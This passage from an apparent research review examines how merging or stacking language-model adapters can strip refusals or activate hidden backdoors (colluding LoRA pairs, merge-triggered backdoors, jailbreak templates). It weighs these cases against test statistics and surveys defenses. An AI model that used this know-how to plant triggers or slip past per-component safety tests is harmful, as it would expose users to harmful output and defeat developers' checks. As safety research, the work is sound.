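Their own figures slightly contradict the first part. All nine Qwen merges scored below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges scored 1.0 to 2.6 points above the pretrained Gemma, and six of the nine Qwen merges also scored above their pretrained version. These scores have no error ranges, and neighboring merges are nearly the same model, so nine results that agree are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. The differences may not matter in practice, but they don't support the word "inherently". The theory doesn't support it either, because a safety score that is nonlinear in the weights can dip below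 both ends of the path between two models.

More seriously, neither test measures refusals. A pretrained model rarely refuses, but it also follows instructions poorly. The pretrained Gemma scored 19.4% on IFEval, while the merge at a share of 0.9 scored 76.2%, almost the same as the instruction-tuned model. If such a merge had also lost many of its refusals, it would be more useful to someone with harmful intentions than either parent, because the pretrained model follows instructions poorly and the instruction-tuned model refuses harmful ones.

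This is a hypothesis, since Hu and colleagues did not test refusals, but Cong and colleagues' results make it plausible. Their equal task-arithmetic merge failed to refuse 42% of the forbidden questions and solved 44% of the mathematics problems, whereas the pretrained ancestor solved almost none. Testing each Gemma merge on HarmBench, with a judge that requires a useful answer, would show whether the hypothesis is correct.

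The second part of the argument is stronger. Anyone who has both sets of weights can make the same merge in minutes, or remove the refusals by other means, so publishing one merge adds little to what a determined person can do. But a company that puts the merge into a product would otherwise have used the instruction-tuned model, so the relevant change for that company is the fall in the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2.

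Increasing the instruction-tuned model's share beyond 1 is not a practical way to strengthen its safeguards either, because performance drops sharply. When Hu and colleagues raised the share from 1.1 to 2.0, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% to 10.3%.

### Merging refusal with recognition of harm

Merging may dilute any skill that only one parent has, so merging two models with different safety skills could weaken both skills. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues tested this in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) with two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one to refuse disguised harmful requests, using WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 examples. They trained the other to grade how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale, using CARES, a set of medical prompts. Then they merged the two in equal shares.

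| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 1B | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Recognition model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

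The merged models kept almost all of their ability to refuse but lost most or all of their ability to grade harm, so a developer who tested only refusals would have considered every merge a success.

Guessing among the four levels would score 25% on the recognition test, but the original model scored 0.3% and the refusal model 0.8%, which suggests that these models seldom gave a grade at all. The merged models may therefore still distinguish mild from serious harm internally, but refuse when asked to grade it. Comparing the probabilities they assign to the four grades would show whether they still have this ability. The recognition model's low refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that responds to a dangerous request with a grade has neither refused nor helped.

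#### The role of update size

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the uneven result to the size of the updates. The refusal model's task vector was about four to five times as long as the recognition model's in every layer. The two vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they were not changing the weights in opposite directions.

It is not obvious why size should matter in a plain average, which halves both vectors. The geometry gives a reason. The average lies at the same distance from both parents, and for orthogonal task vectors that distance is

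½·√(‖τ₁‖² + ‖τ₂‖²)

If the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the recognition vector, the merge moves the recognition model 2.1 to 2.5 times as far as its own training did, but moves the refusal model only about half as far as its training did. It is therefore unsurprising that the effect of the smaller update was lost.

TIES favors the larger update more directly, through its trimming and its choice of sign. Where the two models' updates had opposite signs, TIES chose the refusal model's sign 73.5% of the time. SLERP gave the same result as the plain average because the two models' weights were nearly parallel.

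To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on about 9,000 examples, the same number used for the recognition model. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. If size were the whole explanation, recognition should have survived this time.

| Merge with the retrained refusal model | Harm level graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused |
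|---|---|---|
| Retrained refusal model alone | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE and TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% |

It did not with any of the four methods. Choudhary and colleagues still consider the experiment causal support for their account, mainly because the DARE and TIES merge recovered some recognition and lost most of its refusals. But that merged model still graded worse than chance, and its refusal rate was back to about that of the original model, so it had lost most of what both parents had learned. The other three merges suggest that recognition is itself fragile and needs something close to the full update. The share of large changes is also a poor measure of the new update's total length, so the updates may still have differed considerably in size. Merging the original pair after scaling their updates to equal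 length would be a cleaner test, which Choudhary and colleagues propose for future work.

They also looked for the damage inside the models by identifying the attention heads, the units that move information between words, that each model needed for its task. The full-data merges still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the recognition model had needed, but those heads no longer did the same job, and none of the merges graded more than 12.9% of the prompts correctly. Someone who checked only which parts of a merged model were active could easily overestimate how much of the recognition model's ability it had kept.

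Update size may also help explain the results of other merges of ordinary models. If a parent without safety training has a much larger update than the chat model, merging the two with equal weights could lose more refusals than those weights would imply. But this experiment used one small model and one pair of skills, and the lost skill was one the other parent never had. It does not show that two models that both recognize harm can lose that ability when merged.

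### A merge with an unsafe parent

Papers about merging ordinary models often cite *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024). As Choudhary and colleagues summarize it, merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. The proposed remedy, safety-aware merging, uses safety data when choosing how to combine the models, so that refusing harmful requests is treated as another skill to preserve.

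The result was an early warning that merging can spread unsafe behavior, but one of the merged parents was unsafe to begin with. Testing that parent would reveal the problem, so the right response is to test every parent and leave out the unsafe one. This would not help if all the parents passed.

Later work has sometimes blurred this difference. Li and colleagues cite the 2024 result as evidence that ordinary merging can compromise safety, and then say that a merged model may answer harmful requests that both parents would reject. The 2024 result cannot establish that, because one of the parents was misaligned. Their own control merges provide only weak evidence for it, from the one Llama 3 request that both parents must have handled safely. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* describes the 2024 result more accurately, as contamination by an unsafe component.

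### Restored and unlocked capabilities

A merge of ordinary models could also become more dangerous by gaining knowledge or skill, even if its refusals were unchanged. The closest evidence is Hu and colleagues' WMDP results, in which every Gemma merge scored slightly higher than both parents on questions about hazardous subjects, by at most 2.4 points over the better one. Seven of the nine merges also outscored both parents on MMLU-Pro, which covers ordinary academic subjects, so merging may simply have made Gemma a little better at multiple-choice questions in general. That would not fully explain the WMDP gains of the merges with shares of 0.8 and 0.9, which scored slightly below the pretrained version on MMLU-Pro. Such a small gain on multiple-choice questions is also far from an ability to carry out something dangerous.

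Merging might have a larger effect on models that have undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. An unlearning update is a task vector, so averaging the unlearned model with an ordinary one should dilute it. If the ordinary parent still has the knowledge, its return in the merged model counts as inheritance, because testing that parent would reveal it. It would be more troubling if two parents had unlearned the same knowledge in different ways and averaging them restored it. This could happen if the weight changes that suppress the knowledge in one parent partly cancel those in the other.

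None of these experiments merged an unlearned model, so they test neither possibility. Testing the second would require merging two models that each fail a test such as WMDP after unlearning, then comparing the result with the same merge of the two models without unlearning. It would also require briefly retraining each unlearned parent on harmless text. If that alone restored the knowledge, the unlearning was too shallow, and merging would be only one of many ways to undo it.

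## How often this happens in public repositories and deployed systems

Nobody seems to have measured how often the combinations people use fail a safety test that their components pass. Public data give some idea of how often people combine adapters or models, and the experiments on untampered components put loose upper limits on how often doing so causes this kind of failure.

### How common merging and stacking are

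Hugging Face, the largest public host, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models and found merges "considerably more rare" than fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies, but it could count only the relationships that publishers had logged. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. A merge that doesn't name its parents looks like any other model, so there is no reliable count of merges.

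Merges are far more common among models in public rankings. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), 81 of the 143 models taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard were merges. The set included only models with known ancestry, so the share for the whole leaderboard may differ. Horwitz and colleagues also found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads. Song and Zheng credit MergeKit, a software toolkit, with making merging possible for people without deep expertise.

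Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, according to Horwitz and colleagues. But people who make images often stack adapters instead, which leaves no merged file to count. Most of this activity happens on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 232,164 models and other assets published there between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94% were adapters.

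*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a second Civitai dataset, allows a rough estimate of how many adapters people use at once. It contains 4.9 million images and the 242,000 adapters used to make them. If each image had used one adapter, there would be about 20 images per adapter. The reported average is 54, because an image made with several adapters counts once for each. If that average covers every adapter in the dataset, the images used about 2.7 adapters each on average. This estimate does not show what share of images used more than one.

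There seem to be no comparable records for language models. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters on Hugging Face. Removing unlicensed, unusual and broken files left the study with 958 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These form 458,403 possible pairs, and no public list shows which pairs people load.

### Public adapters that do not fit their base model

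Someone who picks adapters from search results may get ones made for different base models. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, drew 80 adapters at random from search results for two base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. They checked whether each adapter named the right base model and whether it changed the weights more than trivially. Only six passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model.

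This does not mean that most public adapters are defective, because an adapter for Mistral v0.2 may work well on v0.2. But a mismatch can sharply reduce performance. Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters into Llama 3.1 at full strength, and the model solved 61.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they added a fifth adapter, advertised for Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3, the score fell to 38.1%. They did not report the fifth adapter's score on its own, so it may have caused the entire drop without interacting with the others.

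The figures for the sound adapters are complete enough to check for an interaction. The base Llama model solved 70.7% of the problems. Adding the four adapters' separate effects to that score predicts 60.1% for the merge, which scored 60.3% in the main experiment. For a pair of Mistral adapters, the same calculation predicts 39.4%, and the merge scored 44.7%. Neither merge scored below its prediction, although sampling error could hide an interaction of several points. These are only two merges, tested on mathematics rather than refusals, but they are among the few measurements of adapters that unconnected people published for their own purposes.

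### The lack of documented cases

The research literature does not seem to contain a documented case, accidental or deliberate, outside a laboratory. Company records, incident reports or user forums might contain one. A database entry that only summarizes the Colluding LoRA preprint would not count, since it would describe Ding's experiment and not an incident.

The closest thing to a real case is a trial on Civitai's own image generator. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary adapters to make pictures of a kind that the platform said it prevented, to show how a malicious user could misuse someone else's adapter. We cannot tell from this trial whether the combination caused the harm, because there are no results for the same prompts without an adapter. Civitai warns that freely mixing incompatible models "may produce unexpected or lower-quality results", but this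 warning is about quality rather than harm.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people are more willing to try an adapter from an unknown publisher than a whole model, because it takes so little to try one. They add that when people run models on their own machines, no safety system can intervene. These conditions make an attack plausible, but they are not evidence that one has happened.

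There are several reasons why real failures could go unreported:

- Few people are likely to test for them. Fewer than 15% of models on Hugging Face come with even an accuracy figure, according to Horwitz and colleagues, and a safety comparison with every parent takes much more work.
- A user who never makes a harmful request will not notice that refusals have gone, and a user who wanted an unrestricted model has no reason to complain.
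- Someone who does notice may blame a parent, particularly if the publisher never tested the parents or did not name them.
- Private repositories hold many more models than public ones, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, and outsiders cannot examine them.

Bin Adil and Aamir describe three disputes from 2024 and 2025 over whether the publisher of a well-known model had misrepresented its origins. Each investigation depended on someone with the right skills happening to spend time on it. An obscure merge is much less likely to get that attention.

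A lack of published cases doesn't show that these failures are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that people use 10,000 different combinations and that 1% of them, or 100, no longer refuse harmful requests. If someone compares one combination in a hundred with its components and publishes one in ten of the failures found, the expected number of published cases is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is about 90%. If half of the combinations had failed, the expected number would be 5, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. Under these assumptions, the lack of reports is good evidence against a failure rate of 50% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%.

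### Limits from the existing experiments

If a share p of all merges fail, the chance that n independently chosen merges all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent merges tested, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
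| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* has the largest test of ordinary merges, but it does not fit this table neatly because each chat model's ten pairs reuse the same five tuned versions. If some versions have a hidden weakness that any partner would expose, ten clean pairs show only that these five versions lack it. In this extreme case, with five independent versions, up to 45% of all such versions could have the weakness, and up to 70% of pairs would include at least one that did. If failures instead depend on the particular pair, the limit is closer to 26% of pairs. Pooling all 60 merges helps less than it seems to, because the same five datasets were used for every chat model.

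The averages also don't show how many merges failed. If a merge counts as a failure when it answers at least 20% of the harmful requests, the 4% averages for DeepSeek and Gemma could each mean zero, one or two failures in ten merges. By the same reasoning, up to five of the 60 merges could have failed. Two failures in ten independent merges would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 51%.

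These limits apply only to merges like the ones tested, which combined lightly tuned models that one team had made in the same way. Public models vary much more, so merges of them could fail more or less often.

### A survey that would give a rate

A useful survey would start with combinations that people use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open language models, counts a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads, and excludes copies that only convert a model for local use. The same rule would remove most abandoned experiments from a list of merges. Sampling merges with equal probability would estimate the share of published merges that fail, while sampling them in proportion to downloads would better estimate the risk for a typical user.

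The surveyors would also need to know each merge's parents, which many publishers do not list. Bin Adil and Aamir developed a tool to recover them. It samples weights at the same positions in a merged model and its possible parents. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted sum of the parents, so a regression on the samples can estimate each parent's share. For one merge made with DARE and TIES, the estimates were within 0.011 of the published shares. The tool needs a list of candidate parents and does not work on merges that change the number of layers.

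A survey would have to exclude some parent models because they are already unsafe. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) drew on 12 public models for each base model. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, one of the 12 was "abliterated", meaning that someone had deliberately removed its refusals. In each set, that model appears in 11 of the 66 possible pairs, or one in six. A survey that kept those pairs could easily report a high failure rate that came almost entirely from the unsafe parents.

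For image adapters, the sample could be more exact, because the Civitai metadata that Wagner and Cetinic collected lists the adapters used for each picture. Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult, because by the end of December 2024, 80% of new images on the site were rated not safe for work, and about 15% of the adapters imitated particular people. A survey would therefore have to use ordinary prompts and adapters with innocuous purposes, and count harmful content only if it appears when all the adapters are used together but not when any one of them is used alone.

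The survey should send the same requests to the base model, every component and the combination, whatever the type of model. Testing 300 merges with two parents each would involve about 900 models, plus a few base models. At 400 requests per model, that is roughly 360,000 answers to collect and judge, or fewer if some merges share parents. A second judge should score the same answers.

The surveyors should calculate the main rate using each combination's actual settings, then rebuild some combinations with other settings to see how much the rate changes. The change could be large. Aharon and colleagues found that their four Llama adapters lowered the mathematics score by about ten points at full strength but only 0.2 points at half strength.

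When real failures are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated rate. If the tests wrongly flag 1% of sound merges, a survey of 300 will produce about three false failures, as many as would result from a true failure rate of 1%. The surveyors should therefore retest every apparent failure with new requests and count only those in which the harm again appears only in the merged model. Three confirmed failures among 300 independent merges would give a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If many of the merges share parents, the interval should be wider.

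Even a large survey would estimate only how often harmful combinations arise by accident. If two of the 958 Llama adapters had been designed to cause harm when combined, a random sample of a few hundred of the 458,403 possible pairs would almost certainly miss them. But their publisher could recommend using them together, so the number of people affected would depend on how many followed that advice.

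## What tests of the parts and of the finished combination reveal

Published tools for screening single adapters did not flag Ding's colluding pair, so a repository has to test adapters together to find such a pair before anyone loads it. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical for a repository, but a company that runs only a few combinations can test them all.

### Repositories and deployers

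Ding considers a repository with 10,000 adapters. Testing each one alone takes 10,000 tests, testing every pair takes about 50 million, and testing every set of three takes about 167 billion. If each test took a minute, one machine would finish the single adapters in a week, the pairs in 95 years and the triples in about 317,000 years.

Ding calls exhaustive testing computationally intractable. This is clearly true of triples and larger sets, but less clearly true of pairs. A thousand machines could test all the pairs in about five weeks. Only adapters for the same base model need to be tested together, and a single machine could test every pair of the 958 Llama 3.1 adapters in the study of recycled LoRAs in about 318 days. Testing each pair at several strengths would multiply the work, and each new upload would have to be tested with every existing adapter.

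A repository can also decide which pairs to test first. It could start with sets that publishers recommend using together, since the publisher of a colluding pair may recommend the combination, as in Ding's scenario. It could then test adapters from the same publisher together, along with the most popular combinations. An attacker could avoid being prioritized by publishing the adapters under two accounts and recommending the pair on another site.

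Loading several adapters at once would reduce the number of tests. A stack of six contains 15 pairs, so covering all 458,403 Llama pairs would take at least 30,561 stacks. The matched image adapters in *LoRango* usually still worked with four unrelated adapters loaded, so this approach might find pairs like them. It looks less reliable for language models, because an unrelated adapter can restore refusals, as Ding's mathematics adapter did for the coding adapter, and six adapters at full strength might leave the model too incoherent to give a harmful answer.

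A deployer needs to test only the combinations it runs. A product that always loads the same three adapters has one combination to test. If users can switch ten adapters on and off, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the deployer may prefer to offer a short list of tested combinations. It can block all the others, which a repository cannot do once people have downloaded the files.

### Why merge weights belong to the test

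A test result applies only to the weights tested, and combining the same components at different strengths or by another method produces a different model. When Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters into Llama 3.1 at full strength, the share of programming problems it solved fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, it solved 56.1%. Safety can also change with merging strength. The altered Llama 3 models in TrojanMerge gave few harmful answers when merged at a strength of 0.4 and many at full strength.

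In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three instruction-tuned models with a mathematics adapter and, separately, with a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. They used four merging methods at five strengths for each pairing, producing 120 merges. They counted an answer as harmful only if both LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier did. When they merged the model with its refusals removed into Qwen 2.5 7B, the harmful response rate on HarmBench rose from 26% at a strength of 0.2 to about 61% at full strength. The choice of method changed the rates by at most 3.5 percentage points.

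The merging method mattered far more in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), which merged specialist models, including one trained to refuse harmful requests. For models with 4 billion parameters, the TIES merge refused up to 68.5% of HarmBench requests, while plain averaging never refused more than 25%. The two results are compatible because Ma and colleagues added one change to a model that already refused, whereas these merges depended on the safety specialist's update to refuse, and averaging shrinks that update.

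The specialists' training also mattered, and the 68.5% came from specialists trained for three times the reference length. Another method, which chose components by their effect on accuracy, peaked at 23% for the 4-billion-parameter models. The preprint suggests that this method may have left out the safety specialist when including it hurt accuracy. A developer who tunes a merge only for accuracy could therefore remove its main safeguard without noticing.

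DARE involves random choices, so two runs with the same settings can produce different weights. A deployer should test the exact file it will use and record the component versions, strengths, method, software version and random seed so others can rebuild it.

### What activates the harm

The right test also depends on what activates the harm. The table compares four cases, assuming that testers don't know which trigger to use unless the table mentions one.

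| Harm | Testing each component alone | Testing the combination with ordinary inputs | Testing the combination with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of refusals (Colluding LoRA) | Does not reveal it | Reveals it | There is no trigger |
| Backdoor that needs a merge (MergeBackdoor) | Does not reveal it, even with the trigger | Does not reveal it | Reveals it |
| Backdoor already complete in one component (BadMerging) | Reveals it only with the trigger | Does not reveal it | Reveals it |
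| Substitution tied to a matching partner (*LoRango*) | Rarely reveals it | Reveals it only if the matching pair is loaded | There is no trigger |

A very small test of the finished combination can reveal a general loss of refusals. With Ding's pair loaded on Llama 3, the chance of getting no harmful answers to ten randomly drawn HarmBench requests would have been about one in 10,000.

Sending more ordinary requests does not help testers find a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase could send thousands of them to the tampered Qwen merges made by Chen and colleagues and still find nothing.

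Whether a test reveals the harmful behavior of a matching pair depends on which adapters the tester loads. A deployer might test one half of a *LoRango* pair with an unrelated adapter and find nothing wrong. That result would no longer apply if the deployer later added the matching half, so any change to the set of adapters calls for a new test.

### Refusals under attack

A merged model can refuse harmful requests that are worded plainly but answer them when someone tries to get around its safeguards. Ma and colleagues tested this with 50 HarmBench requests and several attacks. One attack used public jailbreak templates, which are ready-made wrappers for a harmful request, and counted as successful if any of six templates worked. The table gives the results for models merged with the mathematics adapter, with ranges covering different merging strengths.

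| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers with jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10–24% | 66–76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–8% | 22–24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% |

Gemma had the lowest rate of harmful responses to plain requests but was one of the easiest models to jailbreak, so an ordinary refusal test was a poor predictor of how well these models would resist an attack.

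However, Gemma was already weak before Ma and colleagues merged anything into it, when the templates worked on 64% of requests. They also found that the original models were vulnerable to another attack, which searches for a suffix that makes the specific model being tested comply. It succeeded on 48% of requests for the original Qwen 2.5 7B and 28–38% for its mathematics merges. For Llama, the figures were 22% and 6–12%. A deployer who tests only the merged model could easily blame the merge for a weakness that the base model already had.

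*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* found that a suffix developed on merged models worked better on other merges than on single tuned models. Ma and colleagues searched for a suffix for each model separately and found no comparable increase. Their comparison differs somewhat, because they merged one adapter into a chat model instead of combining two tuned models, and each rate comes from only 50 requests. Still, their result makes it less likely that ordinary merging weakens models' defenses in general.

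### Repairs for a bad or weakened component

Most published repairs address harm that a test of one component could have found. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), for example, repairs single models that became less safe during ordinary fine-tuning. For each layer of an adapter, it estimates the directions in which safety training originally moved the weights and measures how closely the adapter's change agrees with them. Where agreement falls below a threshold, it blends in the same layer from a separate adapter trained on safe responses. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

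The table shows results for four models tuned on school mathematics. The rates are for DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, with LlamaGuard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% |

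The repair had little effect on accuracy on the mathematics problems, which fell by 0.4 points for Llama 2 and rose slightly for the other three models. Three of the four models also ended up safer than before tuning, probably because the added layers came from an adapter trained specifically for safety. But each experiment began with one weakened model, so the results do not show whether SafeMERGE would help with adapters that are harmful only together. Someone could add several adapters together and repair the sum as if it were one adapter, but Djuhera and colleagues did not test this.

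#### AlignMerge

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, built safety into the merge itself. Their method, AlignMerge, looks for merged weights that minimize

L = L(distance) + a·L(sensitive directions) + b·L(budget)

where a and b set the importance of the two safety terms. The distance term keeps the merged model close to its components. The sensitive-directions term penalizes changes to which safe behavior is especially sensitive, estimated from gradients at the base model. The budget term applies a penalty if the merged model's alignment score falls below a chosen fraction of the base model's score. This score measures how cleanly the model's internal activations separate safe behavior from unsafe behavior.

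Roy and colleagues merged a safety-trained model with task specialists in five model families. For Llama 3 8B, the safety-trained model had a toxicity rate of 6.1%, and the two specialists had rates of 25.8% and 24.1%. The merged model had a rate of 22.7% with plain averaging and 8.3% with AlignMerge. Across the other four families, the mean rate was 23.4% with plain averaging and 8.9% with AlignMerge. Removing either of AlignMerge's safety terms raised the Llama rate to about 14%, so both contributed.

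The specialists were already more toxic than the instruction-tuned base model (18.4%), and the plain average was less toxic than either specialist. AlignMerge therefore reduced toxicity that the specialists had brought into the merge. Roy and colleagues did not test it on components that were harmful only when combined.

In theory, the sensitive-directions term would not penalize either change in the earlier example, where harm depends on the product w₁·w₂, because the gradient at the base model is zero. The budget term might still work, because it uses the alignment score of the merged model, which contains both changes. But it would help only if that score fell when refusals failed. An experiment on a colluding pair could check this.

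#### Subtracting a backdoor

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken an unknown backdoor by subtracting a known one. The defender trains one image model with a simple backdoor, such as a white square that triggers a chosen label, and another without it. The difference between their weights is a backdoor vector. Subtracting this vector during a merge should also weaken the attacker's backdoor if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways.

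They tested the idea on CLIP image classifiers by merging one backdoored model with nine clean ones. The table gives the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label when the defender used a white square as the trigger.

| Attack and image dataset | No defense | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 66.8% |
| A stronger attack by Pawlak and colleagues, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 94.7% |
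| The same stronger attack, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.83% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a point in each case. A different defender trigger worked somewhat better on CIFAR100, lowering the BadMerging rate to 16.6%, but had little effect on the stronger attack on ImageNet100. Even after the larger reductions, an attacker could still use the backdoors. In every test, a single component carried the backdoor, and Pawlak and colleagues did not try the defense on language models.

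In tests, BadMerging-type triggers kept working even in merges made entirely from clean models, because they exploit weaknesses in the shared pretrained model. A tester who finds such a trigger working should therefore try it on a clean control merge before concluding that someone tampered with a component.

#### Removing the part that weakens refusals

SubSafe-Merge, the repair proposed by Ma and colleagues, estimates which weight directions control refusal by comparing a safety-trained model with a public copy that someone has modified to remove its refusals. It then removes the part of each task vector that lies along those directions and merges what is left.

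The countermeasure was tested on three safety-trained models, each merged with an unrestricted model at a strength of 0.6. It reduced the harmful response rate on plain requests from 46% to 18% for Qwen, from 31% to 18% for Llama and from 59% to 48% for Mistral, returning each model to about its original level. Mathematics accuracy barely changed. Under the suffix attack, the rate fell from 54% to 36% for Qwen and from 34% to 16% for Llama, but only from 68% to 66% for Mistral, whose original rate was already 50%.

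SubSafe-Merge's success depended heavily on how the unrestricted model had lost its refusals. Another unrestricted model, made by further training instead of directly removing refusals, raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced it only to 45%. The method also failed to reverse a smaller loss of refusals after ordinary instruction tuning.

All of these tests used one bad or weakened component. With task arithmetic, removing the chosen directions from each task vector gives the same result as adding the vectors first and then removing the directions from the sum. The method therefore can't detect an interaction separately, and it could stop one only by removing the part of a component that the interaction needs.

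### Repairs for the finished merge

Other recent defenses change the model after merging. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) trains a weight change on a task designed to counter backdoors, then merges it into the compromised model. It assumes the attacker contributed one bad component. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) addresses backdoors that merged image generators inherit from their components. Repairing the merged model could in principle also remove a backdoor that works only after merging, since the complete backdoor is present by then.

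Chen and colleagues tested repairs against their own backdoor. Further fine-tuning of the merged model reduced the harmful response rate on triggered requests from more than 85% without a repair to below 25%, which could still be well above the 0–6.7% of the control merges. Other repairs left the rate above 80% in models merged with TIES.

The repair methods ranked differently when applied to the tampered model *before* merging. Pruning, which deletes selected weights, and CROW, a method for removing backdoors from language models, both worked well. Fine-tuning backfired because it made the backdoor active in the tampered model by itself, and the merged model inherited it. A tester with the trigger could have found the problem before the merge, but one who ran only ordinary requests might have thought the repair had succeeded.

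Chen and colleagues recommend checking for backdoors and repairing them both before and after merging. Li and colleagues also call for checks during merging and for merging methods that preserve safety constraints. No published work seems to have tested any of the named repairs on Colluding LoRA, TrojanMerge or *LoRango*. For a general loss of refusals, a deployer could check whether a repair had worked by repeating the refusal test. Chen and colleagues could measure their repairs only because they knew the trigger, and a deployer usually would not know the trigger for someone else's backdoor.
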